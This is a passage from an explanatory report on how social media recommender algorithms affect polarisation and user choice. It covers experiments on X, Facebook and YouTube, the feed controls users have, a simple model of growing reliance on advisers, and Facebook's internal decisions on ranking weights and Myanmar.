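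Quitting a platform removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking, so if the algorithm influences people through the accounts they follow, quitting should have a larger effect than switching feeds. Experiments in which people quit Facebook provide some evidence that it does. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In the 2020 project, people who deactivated it before the election reported somewhat fewer net votes for Trump, although this result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. However, quitting also removes friends' posts, groups and advertisements, and frees up time, so these results do not isolate the effect of follows.

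These results describe X in the summer of 2023, when Musk had owned it for less than a year and had not yet endorsed Trump. X has since replaced its ranking model, and nobody has shown that the current one has the same effect. The asymmetry may stay relevant longer than the direction of the shift, because any recommender that suggests accounts to follow could produce it.

This explanation may also account for the Facebook and Instagram results. The users in that experiment already had the algorithm, like the group on X whose opinions did not change. If the explanation is right, Guess and colleagues' result would be expected whether or not the algorithm had influenced people. To find out whether it had, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for people who had been without it, and there are few such people on platforms where an algorithmic feed is the default.

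### Changing what the algorithm promotes

Switching from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one changes many things at once. Users see more news, less entertainment, fewer popular posts and nothing from strangers. If their attitudes don't change, the effects of some of these changes may have cancelled out. A more precise experiment keeps the algorithm and changes only one kind of post.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each participant's For You feed to a language model, which flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. About a tenth of the posts participants saw before the intervention met this standard.

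The researchers ran two parallel experiments with a total of 1,256 participants. In one, the extension moved flagged posts so far down the feed that people saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, it inserted extra flagged posts at random positions, so that people saw 23% more. Each experiment had its own control group with an unaltered feed. After three days of observation and seven days of altered feeds, participants rated the opposing party on the feeling thermometer.

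| Change to the feed | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

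Most accounts of the study point out that two degrees is as much as American polarisation has grown in about three years. This makes the effect sound large mainly because the average has moved so slowly, at well under one degree a year. The confidence intervals also come close to zero. Adding a modest number of hostile posts had as large an effect as removing nearly all of them, which is odd but may be chance, given how wide the intervals are.

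Piccardi and colleagues' experiment shows that hostile posts make people colder towards their political opponents, so a ranking that promotes such posts can have this effect. It does not show that X's ranking makes people more polarised than they would be without one, and Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect when they tested this. Scientific American's headline, *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, therefore overstates the finding. Piccardi and colleagues also found that posts flagged as hostile got no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts as a whole got more than non-political ones. Ranking by engagement would then favour hostile posts mainly because they are political.

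The effect on engagement was small and uncertain. The 2024 version of the paper found no statistically significant change in visits, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version *Science* published in 2025, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

A ten-day study cannot show whether the effect fades, lasts or grows. Stray and colleagues ran their five alternative rankings for months and found that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party fell by about 1.5 degrees on average. A broader index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People felt slightly warmer towards the other party, but also slightly cooler towards their own.

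All five rankings had effects in the same direction, but only two of the effects were statistically significant on their own. One of these two rankings added news from reliable outlets (0.044 standard deviations), and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones (0.042). A version that promoted constructive posts without demoting hostile ones had no clear effect. This fits Piccardi and colleagues' finding that hostile posts matter, but the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

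The researchers also measured support for political violence, empathy for opponents, knowledge of the news and well-being, and found no effect on any of them. Even the ranking that added news did not leave people better informed. Many participants had stopped answering surveys by the end, though they did not differ noticeably from those who stayed.

An effect of one or two degrees is very small, but it seems credible because two teams found it using different methods. Both teams could alter feeds only in desktop browsers, so a platform that also changed its ranking on phones might have a larger effect.

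### YouTube

Much of the early worry about radicalisation concerned YouTube. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) traces it to Zeynep Tufekci's 2018 suggestion that the site's recommender kept people watching by offering ever more extreme videos. Researchers tested this with audits, recording what the system recommended, and got conflicting results. One large audit found that recommendations could lead users to extremist channels, while another found that YouTube favoured mainstream media.

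Even a perfect audit would not show what people would have watched without the recommendations. A user who searches for extreme videos may get extreme recommendations and still watch milder videos than she would have found on her own. Records of real viewing show what people clicked, but not what else YouTube offered them.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They chose 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022, and deliberately included many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, they had four bots watch the same 60 videos the person had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.

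One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one always took the top recommendation beside the current video, another picked at random from that sidebar, and the last picked at random from the home page. If the recommender was pulling people towards extremes, these three bots should have ended up with more partisan videos than the real person.

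Following YouTube's recommendations led to less partisan videos than people chose for themselves. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist news but large for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, who were choosing more extreme videos than YouTube was recommending.

In a second experiment, bots with a history of far-right viewing switched to moderate news. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, regardless of how long the history was. The home page took longer to change, especially for bots that had watched more far-right videos.

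This is strong evidence that YouTube was not leading most viewers to extremes in 2021 and 2022. It does not show the same for the version Tufekci criticised, because YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. The method also treats each person's viewing as a record of her own preferences, but the recommender may have helped form those preferences before the records began. Like switching off Facebook's algorithm, the method measures what the recommender was adding at the time and would miss an influence that people had already absorbed.

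Most audits have looked at the United States. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), a study of YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign, notes that a simple left-right scale cannot distinguish a system that favours one side from one that favours whatever is far from the mainstream. A country with more than two main parties is a better place to look for the difference.

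Audits with bots can't measure people's opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that did, in which nearly 9,000 people used a website built to resemble YouTube. The site showed real videos, but the researchers adjusted its recommendations to be either balanced or slanted. The slanted recommendations had limited effects on people's political opinions.

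In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes. The experiments suggest that a single session in a "rabbit hole" is unlikely to convert many people, but they provide little evidence about the effects of daily use. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks, and an effect that builds up over weeks could easily be too small to detect after half an hour.

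### Taking the choice back

Switching to a chronological feed takes a few seconds and changes the feed immediately, but the asymmetry on X suggests that it gives users back less control than it appears to.

A user who has spent time on an algorithmic feed may follow some accounts only because the algorithm recommended them. If she switches it off, it stops ordering the posts in her feed, but she still follows those accounts, so its past recommendations can continue to affect what she sees.

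A user can unfollow any account, but she would have to go through the list of accounts she follows and decide which to keep, and the opinions guiding those decisions may also have shifted. On YouTube, by contrast, a bot could clear the sidebar of far-right videos by watching other things for a while. The software's record of past behaviour may be easier to overwrite than the user's habits and opinions.

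It is debatable whether this counts as a loss of control. Following an account is more deliberate than pausing on a video, and recommenders exist largely to help people find accounts they like. If the algorithm had led people to follow bicycle mechanics, nobody would say they needed to recover from it. Judging the political follows a problem would require knowing whether people would endorse them on reflection or would have found similar accounts anyway, and Gauthier and colleagues did not ask. The shift was also small, and party loyalties did not change.

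The asymmetry weakens a common defence of delegation, that people can safely hand over a choice as long as they can switch the system off again. It also means that finding no change after switching a system off is poor evidence that the system had no effect.

These experiments also don't show what would happen if everyone turned the algorithm off at once. In the experiments on real platforms, only a tiny fraction of users got a different feed. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking can also influence users indirectly, by changing what people post. A politician who learns that insults reach more people may write more of them, and followers who have opted out of the algorithm will see those posts in their chronological feeds too.

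## What users can do to steer or refuse the feed

A user can influence her feed in several ways, including switching it to chronological order. The mildest methods, such as skipping a video, only give the recommender more information about her. The strongest replace the recommender or do without it.

### Likes and skips

People steer an algorithmic feed whenever they use it. Meta distinguishes explicit signals, such as liking a post or commenting on it, from implicit ones, such as viewing it.

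In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used bots on TikTok's mobile app to measure how much this steering changes the feed. Each bot searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching any on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of what the cooking bot saw, compared with 8.5% for a bot that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%.

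The researchers then cloned these accounts by recording the data that the app sends to TikTok about what a bot has watched and sending it again on behalf of new accounts. This gave them several accounts with the same history, which they could then have behave differently. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it and 16%, or 32 videos, for clones that skipped it. Skipping therefore reduced the number of cooking videos but did not eliminate them.

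### "Not interested"

Many apps also have a "not interested" button. When clones pressed it after each cooking video, only 4.75% of the videos in their feeds were about cooking, a share the researchers could not distinguish from that of a new account. These clones had watched each video before rejecting it, so the button outweighed the viewing. In 15 further runs on three topics, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

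However, pressing "not interested" doesn't guarantee that similar posts will disappear. On X, a prediction that the user will press the button only lowers a post's score, so the post can still rank highly if the model also predicts that the user will reply to it. Muting a word has a much stronger effect, because X removes every post that contains it. TikTok also has keyword filters. Since 2025 they have covered related words, so a user who filters out "remodeling" also stops seeing posts that mention "renovation" (Ammon News, *Social media's next evolution*, 2026).

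Kaplan and colleagues also tested what happens when a user who has been rejecting a topic starts watching it again. They counted a "relapse" if the user's account then got significantly more videos on the topic than a cloned account that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
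| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

A feed is sometimes right to bring back a topic the user had rejected. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed her mind, and the feed would be worse if it didn't adjust. But a man who is trying to give up gambling might want his earlier instruction to hold even when he has a weak moment, and neither skipping videos nor pressing the button guarantees that.

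The button also helps only people who find it. On TikTok, users have to press and hold the video or open the "Share" menu. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) gives the best figures on how many people know about such controls, though they are for YouTube and several years old. Researchers surveyed American adults for the study and ran 140 bots in August 2022. Each bot watched 40 videos on one subject, such as alt-right politics, and most then used a single control 40 times to try to get rid of the subject.

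| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos, among those who knew of it | Change in unwanted videos on the bots' home page |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | −88% |
| Deleting a video from the history | 51% | 54% | −77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | −49% |
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | −45% |

Nearly everyone knew about the "dislike" button, the least effective of the four controls, but 44% of people didn't know about the most effective one. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that a little under half of people who had been bothered by unwanted videos had ever pressed "not interested".

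None of the controls had a significant effect on the recommendations in the sidebar beside a video. This may be because the researchers always checked the sidebar with one of the unwanted videos open, and its recommendations depend heavily on the current video. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' experiment, far-right videos did disappear from the bots' sidebars, but the bots were watching other videos by then.

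In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation also published a study of YouTube's controls, based on real users, and judged them largely ineffective. The two results may be compatible, because a bot presses the button 40 times, whereas a person may press it twice and expect the subject to disappear. Kaplan and colleagues similarly note that on TikTok a control can have a statistically significant effect and still fall short of what users expect.

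Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier bot studies after three years and found significant changes. Data obtained for the study under European privacy law also suggested that TikTok's recommender may have ignored some of the bots' explicit actions. The 2022 figures for YouTube therefore describe the platform as it was then, and the TikTok figures may soon be outdated too.

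### Resetting the history

Instagram users who are unhappy with their whole feed can try to start again by resetting their suggested content. According to SWGfL, a British online safety charity, the reset tool also lets people review the accounts they follow and unfollow those they no longer want. Including this step makes sense because the experiment on X suggests that an algorithm's influence can persist through the accounts people follow.

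Instagram warns that recommendations will become personal again over time after a reset. Kaplan and colleagues' bots give some idea of how fast this can happen, because their new accounts were much like reset ones. TikTok had filled about two fifths of their feeds with the chosen topic within 200 videos, which would take about 35 minutes to watch at the pace Narayanan assumed for a regular TikTok user. The bots pursued only one topic, so a real user's feed would probably take longer to settle.

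A reset also discards everything the system had got right. Someone tired only of diet videos would lose her bicycle repair videos too. As a milder option, Instagram lets users pause all suggested posts in the main feed for 30 days.

### Asking in plain language

Since late 2025, several operators have let users describe what they want in words.

| Tool | Launch | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
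| Instagram's "Your Algorithm" | December 2025 for Reels, June 2026 for the main feed | Edits a list of topics |
| Threads' "Dear Algo" | February 2026 | Makes a request in a public post, which lasts three days |
| Threads' "Your Algo" | June 2026 | Makes a private request, which lasts one, three or seven days |
| Facebook's prompt | October 2026 | Types interests to add or remove |
| YouTube's "Custom Feed" | By November 2026 | Types a description of a feed |

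Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes the most developed of these tools. Users see an AI-written summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and can type in topics they want more or less of. The change applies across the app. Posts recommended because of a topic on a user's list carry a label such as "From Running". On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users could at first make a request only by publishing it, as Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook's version uses a chatbot prompt. The Indian newspaper Jagran covered the launch of YouTube's version in *अपनी भाषा में लिखकर तैयार करें मनपसंद फीड* (2026) ("Write in your own language to create the feed you like").

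These tools let users state what they want instead of leaving the system to infer it from their behaviour. But Instagram did not explain in its announcement how much weight a typed request gets relative to that behaviour. If a user asks for less celebrity news and then keeps opening it, the system has to favour either her request or her behaviour. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, write that recommenders tend to favour past engagement over the broader goals people express.

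Instagram's tool is also limited to topics. Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026) reports that a request for "posts from people I follow" returned no results. Mosseri wrote at launch that following accounts used to be a meaningful way to shape a feed but "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. He added that Instagram was working on support for requests about people, moods and types of content.

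A user can choose the subjects of the posts she sees, but the operator's proxy still determines which posts on those subjects rank highest. If she asks for running videos, the system can still pick the ones most likely to keep her scrolling.

The operators' announcements do not give figures for how many people use these tools. Social Media Today predicts that most people will ignore Instagram's, as they have ignored other settings they said they wanted, but offers no data. There also seems to be no independent audit yet. A good way to do one would be to give two accounts the same history, type a request into one, and compare the feeds.

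Wu and colleagues tested finer controls with 19 people, using a TikTok-like mock-up. Sliders set how much the recommendations should depend on factors such as search history, location and friends' activity, and another setting favoured recent behaviour over old. Participants liked having this influence. But people often like a control panel when a researcher shows it to them, and interviews can't show whether they would still be adjusting it a month later.

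### Replacing the recommender

A chronological feed does not use the ranking score. Instagram has one for followed accounts, and EU law gives users of the largest platforms a right to a feed that does not rely on profiling (explained in a later section). In Gauthier and colleagues' sample of X users, 24% were using the chronological feed before the experiment began, while 46% of Americans told YouGov they preferred such feeds. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that many people who prefer chronological feeds do not use them.

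Users can also replace the platform's recommender with a different one. On Bluesky, outside developers can build their own feeds from the platform's posts, so a user can change the algorithm without losing her contacts. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for building such a feed. The user describes her ideal feed, for example funny posts about dogs and news of Arsenal football club, with nothing distressing. A language model suggests accounts, hashtags and existing feeds to draw on, and she edits the list. She then writes instructions about what to include or leave out, and decides whether recent, popular or relevant posts should come first.

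This gives her more control than Instagram's topics do, because she chooses where the posts come from and how the software ranks them. But she still leaves a language model to decide what counts as funny, and she may find its decisions as hard to explain as X's predictions. The main difference is that she can edit the instructions or switch to another feed if she dislikes the results.

In *What happens when social media users take back control?* (Schwarz, 2026), fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai, a feed builder, for an average of 12 days. Most enjoyed being able to shape their feeds but found that it took considerable effort. People who join a small, open network and volunteer to test a feed builder are probably more interested in shaping their feeds than most, so other users are likely to mind the effort more.

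Bonsai needs a network that allows outside software, such as Bluesky or Mastodon. On X or Facebook, a browser extension can reorder posts after they arrive, as in several of the experiments described earlier, but it is mostly limited to the posts the operator has sent.

Leaving is the surest way to refuse a feed, but it may not reduce a person's overall use of recommenders. People may spend some of the freed time on other apps that have them, as they did in the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram.

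### Why people keep the default

One reason is that the alternatives take more effort. The default feed works as soon as users open the app, but to use any alternative they have to learn that it exists, find it and often maintain it. For example, a request on Threads expires within a week. The benefit of any one adjustment is also small, because skipping a bad video takes a second.

The alternative may also be less enjoyable. Mosseri argues that a feed is dull if only one in fifty friends posts anything, and says this is why recommendations filled the gap. People also used their feeds less when researchers switched them to chronological order, which suggests the same thing. The problem reinforces itself, because friends have less reason to post in a feed that few people read.

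Leaving also has a social downside, which depends on whether other people leave too. Suppose a student would be better off by 2 points without Instagram's feed, but her classmates arrange everything on Instagram, and staying in touch with them is worth 5 points to her. She loses 3 points if she leaves alone but gains 2 if the whole class moves to another app and keeps in touch there. If all her classmates are in the same position, each will stay, although they would all prefer to leave together.

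The numbers are invented, and the trap may be weaker now that people share so much in private messages, which do not need a feed. But Instagram puts messages and the feed in the same app, so someone who stays for the messages still has the feed one tap away.

### How reliance could grow

Habit may also keep people on the default. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a simple model of how such a habit could form with an AI adviser that can only talk, so that a person is always free to ignore it. In the paper's example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she could not work out the route herself. Her goals have not changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

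In the model, reliance is a number from 0 to 1, the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. It changes in each round of use:

next reliance = (1 − *d*) × current reliance + *n* × (1 − current reliance)

Here *n* is how strongly use builds reliance, and *d* is how fast reliance fades. The growth term shrinks as reliance rises, because there is less independent behaviour left to convert. With *n* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.02, someone who starts with no reliance gets these results:

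| Round | Reliance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.70 |

Reliance stops rising when each round's gain equals its loss, at *n*/(*n* + *d*), or about 0.71. If the values of *n* and *d* were swapped, it would settle at about 0.29. So even a weak tendency to form a habit can lead to heavy reliance if the habit fades more slowly than it forms.

In the model, reliance also takes longer to lose than to gain. With the same numbers, reliance rises from zero to half its final level in about ten rounds. If the adviser stopped building reliance once it reached 0.71, it would take about 34 rounds to fall by half.

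These values of *n* and *d* are only illustrations, and Oberman calls the equation a caricature. Applying it to feeds is an analogy that fits some feeds better than others. On YouTube, users can search for a video, visit a channel they follow or take a recommendation, so recommendations could make up a growing share of their choices, as the model describes. On TikTok's For You page, everything is a recommendation from the first visit, so reliance has little room to grow. The model also leaves out people who use a recommendation to form their own plan, such as someone who sees a recommended recipe and looks for a better one.

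### When keeping the default is reasonable

The equation has no term for the quality of the advice, so a driver with excellent directions would follow the same curve as one with terrible directions if *n* and *d* were the same. High reliance therefore doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong. Oberman accepts that limiting an adviser's influence would block helpful influence as well as harmful influence.

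Many people could reasonably decide that their feed is not worth managing. They already let others make many small choices for them, such as the order of songs on the radio, and a poor choice of video matters less than a wrong turn. Milli and colleagues' survey suggests that someone who uses Twitter mainly for entertainment would gain little by switching to a chronological feed. People who use it for politics have a better reason to make the effort, since the algorithm did worse on political tweets.

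This defence works best for people who know the alternatives and could easily return to them. It is weaker for the 44% who had never heard of YouTube's "not interested" button, and for anyone whose friends no longer post. Operators can't distinguish these groups by counting how many people keep the default, because a satisfied user and one who has never opened the settings look the same in their records. An operator could learn more by giving a random group of new users a chronological feed by default and letting them switch to the algorithmic one with a single tap. If most of them switched, that would be good evidence that people want the algorithm. If most users kept whichever feed they were given, much of their apparent preference would be due to the default.

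## How far companies control their own recommenders

An operator can change the default feed for everyone at once, which no user can do. Its staff also set the ranking weights and the filters. But they leave decisions about individual posts to a model whose predictions they can't fully explain, so some writers argue that operators have lost control too.

A feed can turn out badly because the company running it couldn't foresee the result, because it noticed a problem and wanted to fix it but couldn't, or because it could have fixed the problem but chose not to, either because of the cost or because rivals would have gained. The software has escaped the company's control only in the second case. In the third, the company still has control and is using it in a way its critics dislike.

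Outsiders can rarely tell these apart, because they see only the feed. Facebook is the main exception, since leaked documents record what its staff knew, what they proposed and what executives decided.

### Facebook's change of objective

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less than before. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site, according to Hagey and Horwitz's (2021) Wall Street Journal article about the leaked documents, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. The staff never fully worked out the cause, but concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of it.

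In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would promote "meaningful social interactions", or MSI as staff called it. He cited research suggesting that watching passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result of the change. He did not mention that engagement had been falling. Concerns about well-being and engagement may both have motivated the change, since a feed that makes people miserable is also bad for business in the long run.

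Facebook measured MSI in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. Suppose a photo of a puppy gets 100 likes, 10 "love" reactions and 5 significant comments. It earns 100 + 50 + 150 = 300 points. A post insulting people from the next town gets 20 likes, 20 "angry" reactions and 30 significant comments, for 20 + 100 + 900 = 1,020 points. (Facebook also multiplied the points according to how the people involved were connected, which this example leaves out.)

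The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Posts shared by close friends were also more trustworthy and more meaningful to users.

### What the staff found

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many users felt that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook executive to complain that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had received 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Peretti also had a commercial reason to dislike the new formula, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in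 the first half of the year.

But Facebook's researchers were reaching similar conclusions. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula favoured. In April 2019, two of them reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the algorithm. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India had similar complaints.

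Politicians have an interest in blaming software for their own insults, and other things were happening in those countries. Nieman Lab reported that divisive topics and angry reactions were prominent on Facebook in data collected about 14 months after the change, but cautioned that such posts might have risen anyway. The researchers' point about reshares has better evidence. When academics removed reshared posts from some users' feeds in 2020, those feeds contained less untrustworthy news.

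Facebook had some excuse for not foreseeing how publishers and parties would respond. A/B tests are bad at detecting such responses, because a party's staff will not change what they write for the 1% of users who get a new ranking. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

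That excuse had run out by April 2019, when the researchers' report described exactly how parties were adapting.

### Which fixes Facebook adopted

That month, one data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. If Ana shared a rumour likely to start arguments among her friends' friends, her friends would be more likely to see it, even if they had little to say about it themselves.

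Early tests showed that weakening this part of the formula for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of falsehoods. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020, and was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She wrote in a memo that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

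The company was clearly unwilling to act, because staff knew what the setting did and had already turned it down for some subjects, but the chief executive would not turn it down elsewhere if engagement suffered. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents, takes a similar view of the company's record overall. *Age of the machines* (Jarvis, 2022) quotes a talk in which she said that Facebook had made many "individual choices for business reasons" and had not set out to give extreme ideas the most reach.

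Zuckerberg had to consider competitors, since users who lost the algorithmic feed in the 2020 experiment spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. A company that makes its feed less engaging may therefore lose business without greatly changing what people watch. It can still make the change, but it has less reason to. Replacing the chief executive would not remove this problem, though rules that bound every operator might.

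Warzel's gloomier explanation, in *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us*, is that Facebook produces bad results however its staff adjust the ranking. Before 2018 the ranking rewarded low-quality articles and entertainment that people consumed passively, and afterwards it rewarded arguments. If every fix replaces one problem with another, Facebook's control over its settings is of little use. However, the history of one emoji suggests that some fixes do work.

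### The angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 the ranking counted each as several likes, because staff thought that choosing an emoji showed a stronger response than a like. In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced what happened to the weight of the angry reaction.

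| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 |

One employee warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press "angry" to show they disliked something, although this would make Facebook show them more of it.

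In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. That July, staff began circulating a proposal to give several of the reactions the same weight as a like, or no weight. This would have been easier than building software to recognise toxic comments, but it required senior managers to accept that some emotions should count for more than others. They rejected a worldwide change at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won.

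Facebook cut the ranking weight of the angry reaction to zero only after further research found that people disliked getting it on their own posts. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

The final change did not reduce activity on Facebook, so the company could probably have made it at least a year earlier without loss. Staff could have discovered this with a test. The delay seems to have come from managers' reluctance to judge between emotions, and perhaps to give up engagement they wrongly thought was at stake, rather than from simple greed or an inability to control the algorithm.

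The angry emoji's importance is easy to exaggerate. In response to the Post's article, the Cato Institute argued that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra weight promoted posts people loved far more. According to a 2020 document, users gave 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" reactions a week. With likes worth one point and both reactions worth five, the angry reactions would have made up less than 2% of the combined points.

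This objection is right about the average post, but angry reactions were concentrated on the posts that worried Facebook's staff. Even on those posts, comments probably mattered more than angry reactions. In the example above, setting "angry" to zero lowers the insulting post's score only from 1,020 points to 920, still far above the puppy post's score.

The documents also describe a failure that no executive chose. When Facebook judged a post to be harmful, it could halve the post's score, and since an average post scored a few hundred, this usually pushed it far down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion, so halving their scores still left them more than high enough to rank first. One employee called it a "scary thought" that civic demotions were "not working".

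For those posts, Facebook had lost the ability to overrule its own ranking and had not noticed. The fault came from multiplying numbers without setting a maximum. Any engineer who looked could have understood it, because it did not involve the complexity of a neural network.

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Soldiers, politicians and Buddhist nationalists had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook for years. The best known of the nationalists was a monk named Wirathu.

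A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate in Myanmar, where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. It called the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission did not estimate how much of the violence there was due to Facebook, but asked for an independent study of that question. It also regretted that the company could not provide figures on hate speech in the country.

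Facebook commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which published it in November 2018. Facebook accepted the finding that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to that admission in his book *Nexus*. In an extract reprinted in The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, he argues that the admission shifts most of the blame to users and makes Facebook's fault sound like a mere failure to moderate. He compares the algorithms to newspaper editors, not printing presses, and writes that they were "making active and fateful decisions by themselves". He contrasts Wirathu with an abbot named Vithuddha, who sheltered more than 800 Muslims in his monastery and told a mob they would have to kill him first. Harari says the algorithms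 could have recommended sermons on compassion, but "they decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories".

Harari is right that ranking a post highly is different from hosting it. Facebook would have had some responsibility for Wirathu's posts even if it had shown them only to his followers, but it had more if its software also put them at the top of the feed or suggested groups where people shared them. There is some evidence from Germany that such suggestions mattered. Jarvis reports Haugen's claim that 65% of the people who joined neo-Nazi groups there in 2016 did so because Facebook suggested the groups.

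The phrase "by themselves" is misleading, however, because Facebook's staff had set engagement as the software's goal. A sermon on compassion would have done well if people had engaged with it more or if the formula had rewarded something else. The software could rank one monk's message above the other's only through its predictions and weights. No one has shown how many people saw Wirathu's posts because of the ranking and how many would have seen them in a chronological feed.

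Other accounts put more emphasis on understaffing. Jarvis cites a Guardian report that Facebook had only two Burmese-speaking moderators around that time. Reuters reported in 2018 that researchers and human rights advocates had been warning the company since 2013. In 2014 a false rape accusation that Wirathu shared on Facebook led to riots in Mandalay in which two men died. Facebook therefore had good reason to expect that posts in Myanmar could lead to violence, even if it could not have foreseen the scale of what happened in 2017.

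Many people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a non-standard way of encoding Burmese letters, which made it harder for Facebook's software to detect hate speech. But human moderators could read Zawgyi. In August 2018 Facebook removed the page of the army's commander-in-chief, and by the end of that year it had about a hundred Burmese speakers reviewing posts. It could have hired them earlier, so the understaffing was mostly a matter of priorities.

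More moderators might not have been enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* argues that moderation may be necessary when a conflict is at its most violent, but that platforms should also stop rewarding divisive posts with wider distribution. Facebook could have done that. By 2020, three years after the killings, it was making ranking changes in Myanmar, one of a short list of countries where it did so.

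Harari's account and the understaffing account are compatible. No employee chose to promote a particular post by Wirathu, and employees could have prevented the software from promoting it. The first point is what one would expect of any delegated task. A newspaper owner who never reads the paper has also left the decisions to someone else, but can still appoint a new editor. (Whether the law holds operators responsible for such recommendations is the subject of the next section.)

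### Clegg's defence

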